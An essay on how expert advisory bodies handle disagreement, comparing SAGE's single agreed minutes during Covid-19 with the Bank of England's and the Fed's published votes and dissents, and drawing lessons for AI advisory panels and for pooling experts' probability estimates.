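SAGE has no permanent members. In January 2020 Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, drew up the first list of participants. They later co-chaired the meetings. Baroness Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, reports in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (2025) that Vallance acknowledged a tendency to appoint people who were already "known".

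Questions for SAGE usually came from the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government. Subgroups did much of the analysis, with separate ones for epidemic modelling, human behaviour and the spread of the virus in buildings. SAGE discussed their papers, and its secretariat wrote a minute that gave one agreed view. Vallance and Whitty approved the minute and briefed the prime minister. Officials could attend as observers, but ministers seldom questioned SAGE's other scientists.

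Very little information came back to the scientists. James Rubin, who chaired the behavioural subgroup, said that advice "often appeared to disappear into a black hole". Their separation from ministers protected the scientists from political pressure, but it left them guessing what ministers would consider. John Edmunds, an epidemiologist at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, told the Inquiry that the modellers had been slow to examine lockdowns in early March 2020. He had been unsure whether such radical measures were politically acceptable. A minister could easily have mistaken this gap in the modelling for a scientific judgement against lockdowns.

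The practice of giving ministers a single agreed view goes back to a 2010 review of the swine flu pandemic, which said they should receive "a unified, rounded statement of scientific advice". Jonathan Van-Tam, one of Whitty's deputies, gave the Inquiry a good reason for it. He said that a prime minister who is offered several opinions will ask the advisers which one to listen to, and will end up relying on one person's view instead of one that many people have tested. Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modelling subgroup, estimated that reaching consensus delayed the advice by two days at most.

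### What the minute left out

A minister who had only the minute could not tell how many participants agreed with it. Hallett found that SAGE left out minority opinions, some of them potentially significant. Mark Woolhouse, an Edinburgh epidemiologist in the modelling subgroup, complained that a single view gives policymakers "an overly limited set of options". Whitty called this a "potential weakness", but pointed out that he and Vallance described the range of opinion when they briefed the prime minister. That was little help to ministers who weren't at the briefing, and it left the two men to decide which disagreements to mention.

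SAGE sometimes labelled its findings as high, moderate or low confidence, much as IPCC authors do. It didn't do this routinely, so ministers couldn't always tell a well-supported finding from an educated guess. Whitty told the Inquiry that SAGE should have labelled its findings more thoroughly from the beginning.

The minute also left out the economy, which was outside SAGE's remit. Ministers relied on the Treasury for economic advice, but the Treasury had no estimate of how many jobs or how much output would be lost with a lockdown or without one. In June 2020, officials discussed setting up an economic version of SAGE but dropped the idea because they thought the Treasury could manage.

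### The decision of September 2020

Infections in Britain began to rise again in late summer. On 14 September the government banned gatherings of more than six people in England, although SAGE had warned that this "rule of six" was unlikely to be effective. Three days later SAGE reported that infections were doubling every 10 to 20 days. It added that these estimates did not fully reflect the reopening of schools, and that the current doubling time could be as short as seven days (*SAGE 57 minutes*, 2020).

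Infections that double every 20 days grow by a factor of 2.6 in four weeks (2^(28/20)), while infections that double every seven days grow by a factor of 16 (2^(28/7)). Boris Johnson, the prime minister, may not have appreciated this difference. In July, Vallance had written in his private notes that Johnson "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times".

On the evening of Sunday 20 September, Johnson met scientists with opposed views by video. Edmunds and Angela McLean, the Ministry of Defence's chief scientific adviser, represented mainstream epidemiology. Oxford professors Sunetra Gupta and Carl Heneghan were there to oppose them, and Anders Tegnell described Sweden's looser approach. Each had submitted a paper. In *The second wave and the urgent need to tighten social-distance measures*, Edmunds (2020) wrote that about 7% of the population had been infected and around 50,000 people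 had died, so letting the virus spread through the other 93% would cause around half a million deaths. Simple scaling gives about 660,000 (50,000 × 93 ÷ 7), so he could have chosen a more alarming figure.

Gupta had argued since the spring that far more people might already be immune than blood tests suggested. If she was right, scaling up from 7% greatly exaggerated the deaths to come. Surveys could have narrowed this disagreement, but the question set for the meeting was "Should the Government intervene now and if so, how?", which invited opinions about policy.

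Johnson (2023) recalls in *Written Statement of Boris Johnson* that the sceptics were reluctant to argue their case and, when pressed, "seemed to agree with SAGE's position". Gupta emailed officials the next day that she felt she had not been able to respond to Edmunds and McLean. Both accounts may be accurate. Goldman recommends that novices watch rival experts answer each other, but this helps only if each expert has a chance to respond.

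SAGE settled its own advice the day after the meeting, so Johnson had heard the objections before he received the formal recommendation. According to *SAGE 58 minutes* (2020), it listed five measures to consider for immediate introduction:

- a "circuit-breaker", meaning a short lockdown
- working from home for everyone who could
- a ban on mixing with other households indoors at home
- closure of pubs, restaurants, indoor gyms and hairdressers
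- online teaching at universities and colleges

SAGE had high confidence that no single measure was likely to bring R below 1. R is the average number of people each infected person infects, and an epidemic shrinks only when R is below 1. SAGE also had high confidence that faster and stricter action would prevent more deaths, but it called the evidence on individual measures "generally weak".

The minute names 27 scientific experts but does not show whether any of them opposed the circuit breaker. Its wording was also loose enough that a minister could read it as either a plan or a list of options, because SAGE said that the country would need a package of measures and then gave a shortlist that "should be considered". The plainest warning, that failing to act would have "catastrophic consequences", was in a supporting paper that the UK Government published later, not in the minute.

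On 22 September Johnson asked people to work from home, the only one of the five measures he adopted nationally, as The Week's *Revealed* reported. He also made pubs close at 10pm. Medley said SAGE had "never discussed" this curfew, according to The Independent.

Johnson denies that the dissenting scientists talked him out of a lockdown, and says the meeting gave him more confidence in SAGE. He says he wanted to give the rule of six a chance, and that he had always placed Edmunds at "the gloomier end of the spectrum". He wrote this three years later for an inquiry into his own conduct, so his account needs some caution, but documents from the time also point to concern about the economy. A briefing for the chancellor, Rishi Sunak, called a circuit breaker "catastrophic" and advised him to "push back strongly", but did not analyse what would happen to the economy without one. The government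 had warnings of catastrophe from both sides and no analysis that compared them. In October Johnson was still asking for "some SERIOUS economic analysis".

On 12 October the government published SAGE's minute and announced three tiers of local restrictions. SAGE later found that the lowest tier did not stop infections from growing and that the middle tier mostly just slowed their growth. Infections fell throughout the highest tier, but most of those areas had added restrictions beyond the national minimum. Johnson put England into a four-week lockdown from 5 November.

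The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* criticised the autumn measures as too weak and faulted Johnson for not imposing the circuit breaker. Hallett thought that acting in late September or early October would have made the second lockdown shorter and milder, and "might conceivably" have avoided it. The other three nations' experience makes this plausible but not certain. *Covid Inquiry* (Owl, 2025), a post on a Devon blog, reproduces the Inquiry's comparison. Wales began a short lockdown on 23 October but still had the highest age-adjusted death rate of the four nations from August to December. The Inquiry attributes this partly to starting late and reopening too fast. Scotland avoided a national lockdown that autumn by imposing strict local measures quickly.

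The modelling suggested that 14 days of much lower transmission in October could delay the epidemic by 28 days, and SAGE had not promised more than that. That delay would have mattered a great deal, because Britain began vaccinating people on 8 December.

In his witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Vallance said that the scientific advice had been clear throughout and that ministers had never settled how much death and illness they would accept. Without knowing that limit, advisers can estimate what a lockdown would do but can't say whether it is worthwhile.

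### Two declarations and their signatures

Two weeks after the meeting with Johnson, Gupta published the Great Barrington Declaration, which she wrote with Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford and Martin Kulldorff of Harvard. They signed it at a free-market think tank in Great Barrington, Massachusetts. They argued that lockdowns were doing terrible harm, especially to the poor and the young. They proposed "focused protection", in which people at low risk would live normally and build up immunity through infection while society shielded the old and vulnerable.

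Opponents replied in *The Lancet* in mid-October with the John Snow Memorandum. They called the proposal "a dangerous fallacy unsupported by scientific evidence". They argued that infections would spread from the young to the old, and that nobody knew how long immunity would last.

Both sides collected signatures. The Declaration eventually had more than 900,000, including about 16,000 from people who described themselves as medical or public health scientists. The Memorandum had about 6,900, from scientists and health professionals. But anyone could sign the Declaration online and tick a box to claim expertise, and Sky News soon found a "Dr Johnny Bananas" among the signers.

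Better vetting would have removed Dr Bananas, but the main problem was that neither campaign surveyed a sample of scientists. Sixteen thousand signatures could reflect the view of a small minority of the world's medical researchers or, if most researchers never saw the petition, of a much larger group. Counting only eminent signers doesn't help either. John Ioannidis, a Stanford epidemiologist who had criticised lockdowns, checked the original leading signatories against a database of highly cited scientists. It included 21 of the Declaration's 47 (45%) and 15 of the Memorandum's 34 (44%).

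The signatures did show that qualified people disagreed, which British ministers had obscured by repeating that they were "following the science". Johnson already knew of the disagreement and had invited Gupta to argue with Edmunds. In Washington, Gupta and her co-authors met the US health secretary the day after they signed the Declaration, and White House officials soon cited it in support of their own approach. Francis Collins, who directed the US National Institutes of Health, privately called for a "quick and devastating published take down". Politicians and officials on both sides seem to have treated the Declaration more as a campaign than as evidence.

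Policymakers would have learned more by asking how the Declaration would protect an old person who lives with a teenager, or the residents of a care home whose staff go home every night. It gave only brief suggestions, such as staffing homes with people who had already acquired immunity. Vaccines then weakened its case more than opposing signatures could have, because many people who avoided infection that autumn were vaccinated before they were exposed to the virus. This was partly luck, since the main vaccine trials had not yet reported when the two sides published their texts. The Declaration had better support for its warnings about children, who lost a great deal of schooling.

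### Combining rival models

Several universities ran separate models and produced different estimates of R, which SAGE's modelling subgroup compared and criticised. Government analysts then combined the estimates with statistical methods that medical researchers use to pool the results of many trials. Ministers received a range for R instead of one team's figure, but the range could still be too narrow if the models shared a mistake. Leon Danon, a Bristol modeller, told the Inquiry that teams from two London institutions had dominated the subgroup and that the advice was less robust as a result.

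Ministers also confused forecasts with scenarios. A forecast estimates what will happen, while a scenario describes what would happen under stated assumptions. In autumn 2020 modellers drafted worst-case scenarios that assumed no further countermeasures, and the government used them in public to justify the November lockdown. When the lockdown helped prevent those outcomes, newspapers and politicians attacked the modellers for getting their "predictions" wrong. The subject is still sensitive. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Module Reports*, the head of the UK's statistics regulator wrote to the Inquiry in February 2026 about how Hallett's own report presented modelling.

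The best test of combined forecasts comes from the US Covid-19 Forecast Hub, run from the University of Massachusetts Amherst. From April 2020 it collected weekly forecasts from more than 90 research groups. Teams predicting deaths in a state one to four weeks ahead had to give probabilities for a range of possible outcomes. The Hub combined the forecasts into a single forecast, called an ensemble, at first by averaging them and from the summer of 2020 by taking the median.

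Estee Cramer and colleagues evaluated the results in 2022. They scored each range of outcomes by its width plus a penalty if the true number fell outside it:

score = width + (2 ÷ α) × distance by which the outcome missed the range

Here α is the probability the forecaster gave to outcomes outside the range, and a lower score is better. Suppose a team is 90% sure that deaths will be between 800 and 1,200, so that α is 0.1. If 1,300 people die, the team scores 400 + 20 × 100 = 2,400. A more cautious team whose 90% range was 600 to 1,400 would have scored only 800. If 1,000 people had died, the cautious team would still have scored 800, but the first team would have scored 400. A team therefore scores worse if its range misses the outcome or is wider than it needed to be. Cramer's team averaged these scores over ranges of many widths.

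Researchers compared 27 individual models of Covid-19 deaths with an ensemble that combined forecasts and with a naive baseline, which assumed that deaths would stay at their latest level. About a third of the models did no better than the baseline. The ensemble's error was roughly 40% lower than the baseline's, and its forecasts were the most consistently accurate over the 18 months to October 2021. Some individual models produced the single best forecast more often, but only the ensemble ranked in the top half more than 85% of the time. An official in April 2020 couldn't have known which model would do well in any given week, so the ensemble was the sensible choice.

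The ensemble did much worse at turning points. It tended to predict too few deaths as a wave began and too many after the peak. Most of the models largely projected recent trends forward, and a median stays with the majority, so it filters out a lone model that correctly predicts a turn as well as those that are wrong. SAGE's minutes carried a similar risk of leaving out a lone correct view. The ensemble's errors also grew with the forecast horizon and were three to five times as large at 20 weeks as at one week. A government can rely on an ensemble to plan next week's hospital staffing, but the ensemble is less reliable at the start of a new wave, when the government most needs a warning.

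### How the virus travelled through the air

Officials can also agree on the wrong answer for a long time. On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) tweeted, "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." It believed that the virus spread mainly in droplets that fall to the ground within a metre or so, and it advised people to keep their distance and wash their hands. If people also catch the virus from smaller particles that float across a room, ventilation and well-fitting masks matter much more.

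Evidence that Covid-19 spreads through the air came early. At a choir rehearsal in Washington State on 10 March 2020, one singer appears to have infected 52 of the other 60, which is hard to explain by droplets that travel a metre. In April, Lidia Morawska, a physicist who studies airborne particles, and a group of colleagues put the case for airborne spread to the WHO. In July she and Donald Milton, a professor of environmental health, published an appeal that 239 scientists supported. Within days the WHO conceded that it could not rule out airborne spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. It did not describe such spread clearly on its website until spring 2021, and did not use the word "airborne" for it until that December.

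Part of the delay came from an old mistake in infection-control guidance, which treated only particles smaller than 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) as airborne. Much larger particles can also stay in the air long enough to infect someone. Researchers who traced the history of the limit concluded that it came from work on tuberculosis, where particles must be smaller than roughly 5 micrometres to reach deep into the lungs.

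Most of the WHO's advisers on the subject were specialists in hospital infection control who had learned the 5-micrometre rule as a fact, and few of them studied how particles move through air. They also demanded more direct proof of airborne spread than they had for droplets or contaminated surfaces. A shortage of better masks probably added to their caution, since declaring the virus airborne would have implied that health workers everywhere needed them. Soumya Swaminathan, then the WHO's chief scientist, said in 2022 that the organization should have acknowledged airborne spread much earlier.

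Morawska and Milton's appeal had 239 supporters, far fewer than signed either declaration, but they were right. The appeal deserved attention because it made a specific claim that experiments and outbreak studies could test, and because many of its supporters worked on that question.

SAGE did better here, perhaps because an engineer, Catherine Noakes, led its subgroup on the indoor environment. Its minutes of 21 September 2020 listed ventilation among the measures that would remain important. The government's slogan that month was "Hands, Face, Space", and the government did not add "Fresh Air" until March 2021.

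### The Inquiry's remedies and the government's reply

Hallett's first report (Module 1, July 2024) covered the years before the pandemic. She found that officials and scientists had prepared for influenza and rarely questioned whether something else might come, which she called groupthink. In her view, advisers lacked the freedom to dissent, and ministers heard too narrow a range of opinion and did too little to challenge it. A similar failure occurred in early 2020. According to the BBC, Vallance admitted that scientists had been "wrong" to think they could adjust restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave.

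Her remedies included outside "red teams" to attack official plans and an independent statutory body to oversee preparedness. She considered the body her most important recommendation. Markson (2025), in *Ministers sidestep 'most important' recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, found that the government agreed "broadly" with her proposals but avoided creating the body.

In her Module 2 report, published in November 2025, she summed up the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late", according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025). But she thought SAGE's consensus approach had been effective on balance, and that recording every variant of opinion would have taken too long in a crisis.

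That is true of every variant, but SAGE could have added a paragraph on the main dissenting view without delaying the minutes, and in less time than it took to agree a common text. A better objection is that naming dissenters could have put them in danger. Two men assaulted Whitty in a London park, strangers threatened to cut the throats of Van-Tam's family, and Gupta's opponents might have treated anyone named as a lone sceptic as unpleasantly as they treated her. SAGE could have avoided this by publishing the dissenters' reasons without their names.

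The UK Government (2026) replied to the Module 2 report in March. On several points it promised less than Hallett had asked for:

| Hallett's recommendation | The government's reply |
|---|---|
| Keep a register of experts and refresh it regularly through open calls | It has a register and will improve selection during 2026. Open calls are a "longer-term ambition". |
| Routinely publish scientific, economic and social advice in an emergency | SAGE papers will appear "as soon as practicably possible". The government made no specific promise about economic advice. |
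| Give advisers standard terms, including pay and security advice | It will review terms and support by 2027 and write guidance on when to compensate employers. |
| Invite the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments to SAGE from the start | It has already changed its guidance. |

Open calls might reduce groupthink the most, because they would let in people the chief advisers don't already know. The government worries about the work of sorting through applications, which is a reasonable concern during a crisis but less so between crises.

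Hallett also wanted SAGE's minutes to state the group's level of confidence, explain the main causes of uncertainty and set out a range of options. This would have helped a minister interpret the shortlist of 21 September. But she did not make it one of her 19 formal recommendations. The government answered only those and passed her other findings to "policy teams for consideration".

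## Central bank committees that vote and publish dissent

Whereas SAGE gave British ministers one agreed minute, the Bank of England publishes how each of the nine members of its Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) voted on interest rates, and why. In a Bank of England speech, *Independence and responsibility*, one member said that members "should not limit themselves to expressing a single MPC view".

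### From the staff forecast to the vote

The government sets the committee an inflation target, currently 2%, and the committee sets Bank Rate, which influences what banks charge borrowers and pay savers. Five members are Bank officials, including the governor, and four come from outside. According to the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Committee*, they serve fixed terms and do not represent groups or regions. A Treasury official attends but has no vote.

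Bank staff present data and analysis before each of the year's eight decisions, and a full forecast every three months. The members discuss these, then the governor puts one proposition to a vote, such as "Bank Rate should be maintained at 3.75%". Anyone who votes against it says which rate they would prefer.

The *Bank of England Act 1998* requires the Bank's published minutes to record how each member voted, and since 2015 the Bank has released them at the same time as the decision. In November 2025 it began letting members explain their own votes, as The Irish Times' *Bank of England holds interest rates at 4%* (2025) reported, and each member now writes a signed paragraph.

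Voting doesn't always produce a majority. In August 2025, four members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee wanted to keep Bank Rate at 4.25%, four wanted 4%, and Alan Taylor wanted 3.75%. The committee had to vote a second time, which it had never done before, according to *Monetary Policy Committee interest rate decision*, a note from the British trade body MTA. Taylor then backed the cut to 4%. Taking the median of the nine original votes would have given 4% without a second vote.

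Members can also disagree with the staff's analysis. In the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Summary, February 2026* (2026), most members put some weight on new staff work that found little structural change in how workers and employers bargain over wages. Huw Pill, the Bank's chief economist, called the work careful and important but drew "different implications" from it.

### Six votes to three

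The committee split again in July 2026, when war in the Middle East had made energy expensive. Inflation was 2.6% and likely to rise. Members disagreed about second-round effects, in which workers seek higher wages and firms raise other prices in response to expensive energy, so that inflation continues after the original shock. All nine accepted that there was little evidence of these effects so far. Six voted to hold Bank Rate at 3.75% and three voted to raise it to 4%. The Bank of England's *Bank Rate maintained at 3.75%* (2026) gives their reasons.

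Megan Greene expected second-round effects to emerge because inflation had been above target for about five years and was nearing the level at which households start to pay attention to it. She also cited staff analysis that assuming strong effects and correcting course later does less harm than wrongly assuming weak ones. Catherine Mann saw the main change as the collapse of an agreement between the United States and Iran, which made repeated price shocks likely. Pill worried about slower, "more insidious" effects as wages and prices caught up with past losses.

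Swati Dhingra, who voted with the majority, thought a rate rise would be disproportionate while demand was so weak. She wrote that the committee would learn more about 2027 wage settlements late in the year and would still have time to act then. Readers can see what evidence she is waiting for and can check her claim about the timing.

Votes for a rate rise grew from none in March to one in April and two in June, according to *UK MPC Official Bank Rate Votes*, an unofficial table. In November the committee raised the rate to 4% by eight votes to one, with Mann wanting 4.25% (Financial News, *Bank of England lifts Bank Rate to 4%*, 2026). It was the Bank's first rise since 2023 (Popowicz, *Bank of England makes first rate hike since 2023*, 2026).

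The committee approved the rate rise the dissenters had wanted, but it has not yet accepted their argument. Energy prices rose steeply between the two meetings, and the committee still saw limited evidence of second-round effects, according to the November minutes. Taylor called his vote a "one-for-now" insurance measure.

Published votes can also help outsiders predict what a committee will do. Petra Gerlach-Kristen, in *Is the MPC's Voting Record Informative about Future UK Monetary Policy?* (2004), measured the gap between the average vote and the rate the committee set, and found that it helped to predict the next change. In July 2026 the average vote was 3.83% ((6 × 3.75 + 3 × 4) ÷ 9), so the gap of 0.08 correctly pointed upwards. In February, though, five members had voted for 3.75% and four for 3.5%, so the gap of −0.11 pointed to a cut. Those votes were good evidence of what members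 thought at the time, but they gave no information about the war that broke out at the end of that month, and the next change was a rise.

### The American committee and its dots

The US Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) has 19 participants when every seat is full, but only 12 vote at any meeting. The statement announcing each decision names any dissenters and briefly describes their dissent. Morningstar's *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement* (2026) records a 10–2 vote to leave rates unchanged, in which Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack "preferred to raise the target range" by a quarter of a point. The minutes, published three weeks later, describe the discussion without naming speakers, using terms such as "several participants".

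Members sometimes dissent over wording alone. In April 2026, three regional Federal Reserve bank presidents accepted the rate decision but objected to a hint in the statement that the next move would be a cut, while Stephen Miran dissented in favor of looser policy. Axios' *Fed holds rates steady amid the most dissents in decades* (2026) reported that no meeting in 34 years had produced so many dissents.

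Four times a year the Federal Reserve (the Fed) also publishes the "dot plot", a chart in which each participant's anonymous dots mark the interest rate they think appropriate at the end of each of the next few years. In June 2026, nine dots showed higher rates by the end of the year, eight showed no change and one showed a cut. Investors could see how divided the committee was, including the participants who had no vote, but not who had placed each dot or what forecast of inflation and employment it was based on. Saphir (2026), in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review*, reports that policymakers themselves concede that the missing link to forecasts is a fault.

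One dot was missing in June because Kevin Warsh, the new chair, refused to submit his. He has long argued that such projections commit policymakers to a path regardless of the data. He withheld his dot again in September, and the chart's future was still under review at the end of November, according to 金融界's *美联储审视点阵图，学者建议改用12个月滚动预测* (2026). Publishing the projections therefore depends on the chair's support, whereas the British votes are backed by an Act of Parliament.

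### Why a group does better than its members

Alan Blinder, a former vice-chair of the Fed, and John Morgan tested whether committees decide better than individuals in *Are Two Heads Better than One?* (2005). Princeton students set interest rates in a simulated economy to keep inflation and unemployment close to their targets. Demand shifted at an unannounced point, and the students had to spot the shift through random noise. They lost points for every rate change. They played alone and in groups of five, sometimes by majority rule and sometimes by unanimity. In a second game with the same design, they had to notice when the mix of coloured balls in an urn had changed.

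The groups of five students scored about 3.5% higher than individuals and, to Blinder's surprise, were no slower. Requiring unanimity did not slow them down much either. This is somewhat reassuring for bodies that seek consensus, though students playing for small rewards have little reason to hold out for their own view.

Clare Lombardelli, James Proudman and James Talbot ran a similar game with students at the London School of Economics in *Committees Versus Individuals* (2005), and tried to find out why committees did better than individuals. Voting explained part of the advantage, because it discards one player's bad decision. Lombardelli and her colleagues attributed the rest to players learning from one another's interest rate choices. Letting players talk added no clear benefit. Lombardelli now sits on the MPC, where she voted with the majority in July.

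The accuracy gained by pooling votes depends on members making different mistakes. Suppose each of nine members has a 60% chance of being right about whether rates should rise. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 73% of the time. If the five Bank officials always vote with the governor, they form a majority, and the committee is right only 60% of the time, the same as the governor alone.

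This worry has some basis. Moneyfacts cited a count showing that internal members had opposed the majority in only five of a possible 100 votes since November 2021. They have been more independent lately. Two deputy governors, Sarah Breeden and Dave Ramsden, voted for a cut in February 2026 when the governor voted to hold, and Pill opposed him in July.

### What happened when members learned of the tapes

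A committee can publish its votes without publishing its debates. For years the Fed taped FOMC meetings to help staff write the minutes, and most members believed that staff then recorded over the tapes. In October 1993 these members learned that typed transcripts existed. Under pressure from Congress, the Fed agreed to publish them after five years. Researchers could then compare what members said when they thought the discussion was private with what they said after learning it wasn't.

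For *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Ellen Meade and David Stasavage read transcripts of Federal Open Market Committee meetings from 1989 to 1997 and noted each time a member voiced disagreement with the interest rate proposed by Alan Greenspan, then the chair. Members did so less often after 1993. Meade had already shown in 2005 that the official record left out much of the disagreement. Members disagreed with the chair in about 30% of cases in discussion but formally dissented in only about 7.5%.

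Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat took a larger sample, covering Greenspan's whole time as chair, in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018). They used software that sorts text into topics by the words that tend to occur together. To separate the effect of publicity from everything else that changed in the 1990s, they compared new members with experienced ones, since a newcomer has more of a reputation still to make:

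effect of publicity = change among newcomers − change among veterans

After 1993, newcomers came better prepared to the committee's discussions of the economy, covering more topics and citing more figures. In policy discussions, they engaged less in back-and-forth and kept closer to the subjects that Greenspan raised. So publicity made them work harder but also conform more. Hansen and his colleagues traced whose topics other members took up later and found that newcomers had become more influential. They concluded that the gain in preparation probably outweighed the harm from conformity. That is a reasonable reading, but they measured influence on the discussion, not whether interest rate decisions improved.

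The Bank of England later tried to keep the benefits of transparency while avoiding the drawbacks. In 2014 it asked Warsh, then a former Fed governor, to review its transparency. On his advice, it waits eight years and then releases transcripts only of the meetings where members decide policy. The earlier discussions stay private, so members can try out ideas without having to defend them in public.

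### The crisis that was not on the ballot

In August 2005 central bankers met at Jackson Hole to honour Greenspan, who was about to retire. Raghuram Rajan, the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), presented a paper, *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* He argued that fund managers and bankers earned bonuses for high returns in good years and lost little in a disaster, so they had reason to take risks that rarely showed. Banks had also kept more of these risks than people supposed. If banks took losses and stopped trusting one another, lending between them could freeze and cause a full-blown crisis.

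Most attendees disagreed with Rajan. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called the premise "largely misguided", and Donald Kohn, a Fed governor, defended Greenspan's view that modern finance had spread risk more safely. Blinder was one of the few who spoke up for Rajan. Two years later, lending between banks seized up much as Rajan had described, though he had given no date and had not singled out American mortgages.

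Rajan had excellent credentials and a specific mechanism, and his audience included several people who voted on interest rates. His argument didn't decide any of the FOMC's votes in the next two years, because members voted on whether rates should go up or down, and a member who feared for the banks had no obvious way to express that concern in a vote. The dissents of 2006 came from Jeffrey Lacker, who wanted higher rates to fight inflation. On 16 September 2008, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the FOMC voted unanimously to leave rates unchanged.

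David Blanchflower, an external member of the British committee, saw the recession coming and spent much of 2008 voting to cut interest rates. In September he lost by eight votes to one. Later figures showed that the economy had been shrinking since the spring, and by March 2009 the committee had cut Bank Rate from 5% to 0.5%. The published record let everyone see afterwards that he had been right and why, but at the time his colleagues outvoted him.

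The IMF's job, by contrast, included warning governments of such dangers. Its Independent Evaluation Office examined why it had not in *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011). The evaluators blamed "a high degree of groupthink" and a belief that large rich economies were unlikely to have a major financial crisis. Some senior staff told them that strongly contrarian views could "ruin one's career". The IMF had held up American and British finance as a model for other countries, and a warning from its own chief economist scarcely affected its advice.

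Voting gives a committee of nine or twelve little protection against an assumption that all its members share. The IMF's board usually decides by consensus and seldom takes a formal vote. The FOMC voted at every meeting, but its members had read much the same economics, and it missed the same crisis as the IMF.

### One forecast for nine voters

A second failure was in the forecast itself. In November 2021 the Bank of England expected inflation to peak at about 5% in April 2022. Ramsden and Michael Saunders voted to raise rates at once and lost 7–2. Inflation reached 9% that April and 11.1% in October. Russia's invasion of Ukraine explains much of the error, but the Bank still asked former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke to review its forecasting methods.

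Bernanke reported in *Forecasting for Monetary Policy Making and Communication at the Bank of England* (2024) that the Bank's forecasts had got worse, though by about as much as those of other central banks. He found that the software was badly out of date and that staff had used their own judgement to compensate for weaknesses in the main model. He wanted the Bank to drop its fan charts, which shade the range of likely outcomes around a central forecast, and to publish alternative scenarios showing how policy would change if particular assumptions proved wrong.

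The July 2026 report contained a central projection and two scenarios, one with much stronger second-round effects and one with none. Members used these to show where they disagreed. Taylor wrote that the more likely outcomes lay between the central projection and the milder scenario, while Greene thought it very uncertain which of the three was most likely. Under the old system, the committee published its vote on the rate, but outsiders could less easily see which view of the economy lay behind it.

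### What AI advisers could borrow

No AI advisory body appears to publish how each member voted on a capability claim. The UN panel offers its disclaimer about broad agreement, and the chair of the International AI Safety Report decides its wording. The US National AI Advisory Committee came somewhat closer by adopting recommendations by vote in public meetings, but those recommendations were policy proposals.

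Scientific advisers can vote by name too, even though they don't have to make a decision as central bankers do when they set a rate. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks its outside advisers to vote this way on questions of evidence, although they have no power over the agency's decision. In November 2020 one panel considered whether a single favourable trial could count as the main evidence that aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, worked. Ten members voted no, none voted yes and one was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug anyway, and three of the advisers resigned, but because of the vote no one could claim that the experts had been evenly split.

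A harder difference to overcome is that the MPC faces the same question every few weeks and sees new inflation figures every month. Its members can therefore discover a mistake and reverse it, though they never learn what inflation would have been at the rate a dissenter preferred. AI advisers would get quick feedback only on capability claims about the near future. For example, they could vote in January on whether AI agents will reliably complete a given kind of week-long software task by June, then publish what happened alongside the reasons for their votes.

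An AI panel that reports once a year also has more to explain each time. Raw Story's *Silence by Trump's Fed chief risks rattling markets* (2026) reports that the Fed will cut its rate votes from eight a year to six by 2028, and that William English, a former Fed official, told the New York Times that "the longer the gap, the more communication does matter".

Signed paragraphs would be the easiest practice to copy. Hinton and Narayanan, who both advised on the 2026 safety report, could each have said whether he expected AI progress to plateau, continue or accelerate by 2030, and what would change his mind. If forty members of the UN panel each wrote 170 words, about as much as an MPC member writes, they would add about 7,000 words to a report.

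Some AI researchers would reasonably decline, because they may need their next grant or job from somebody the paragraph offends. An MPC member, by contrast, has a fixed term and a salary from the Bank. Junior members of an AI panel might also defer to a famous chair, as newcomers on the FOMC did to Greenspan. The panel could reduce this deference by collecting everyone's vote and reasons in writing before the chair speaks.

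## Combining experts' probabilities into one estimate

A government that wants a single estimate of the chance of a disaster from several experts needs a rule for combining their answers, which can be any number from 0 to 100%. A monetary policy committee can vote instead, because its members choose among a handful of interest rates.

### Two experts and two averages

If one expert gives a disaster a probability of 0.1% and another gives it 20%, the arithmetic mean of their estimates is about 10%.

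A common alternative is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so these two experts' odds are about 0.001 (0.001 ÷ 0.999) and 0.25 (0.2 ÷ 0.8). The rule multiplies the odds, takes the square root, and turns the result back into a probability:

pooled odds = √(0.001 × 0.25) = 0.0158, which is a probability of about 1.6%

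A government that pays for a safeguard whenever the risk exceeds 5% would buy it under one rule but not the other, given the same advice from the same two experts.

The choice hardly matters when experts are close together. For estimates of 8% and 12%, the arithmetic mean is 10% and the geometric mean of odds is 9.8%. The methods differ more when experts are far apart, because the arithmetic mean then depends almost entirely on the higher estimate. If one expert says 20% and the other says one in a thousand, the arithmetic mean is 10% and the geometric mean of odds is 1.6%. If the second expert instead says one in a million, the arithmetic mean is still 10%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 0.05%. A single sceptic's extreme confidence can therefore greatly lower the geometric mean of odds, though it has almost no effect on the arithmetic mean.

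The better rule depends on why the experts disagree. If one has the right theory and the other the wrong one, and an official can't tell which, the risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.1%, so the combined estimate is about 10%, the arithmetic mean. If both share a theory and each misreads the evidence a little, an estimate ten times too high is perhaps as likely as one ten times too low, and the geometric mean fits better. If they hold different evidence, no average is right. Suppose two experts both start at 10%, and each finds independent evidence that raises the estimate to 20%. By the rule for updating odds that Goldman applies to testimony, someone with both pieces of evidence should estimate 36%, which is higher than either expert's estimate.

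The dispute between Hinton and LeCun looks most like a clash of theories, which favours the arithmetic mean. But equal weights assume that each theory is equally likely to be right, which is much of what the two men dispute.

A single number also hides how much the experts disagree, which an official needs to know. Estimates of 0.1% and 20% average about 10%, the same as if both experts had said 10%, though neither expert believes that figure. Because the two estimates differ by a factor of 200, it would be worth spending a good deal on research to find out which is right, whereas there would be little to gain if both experts had said 10%.

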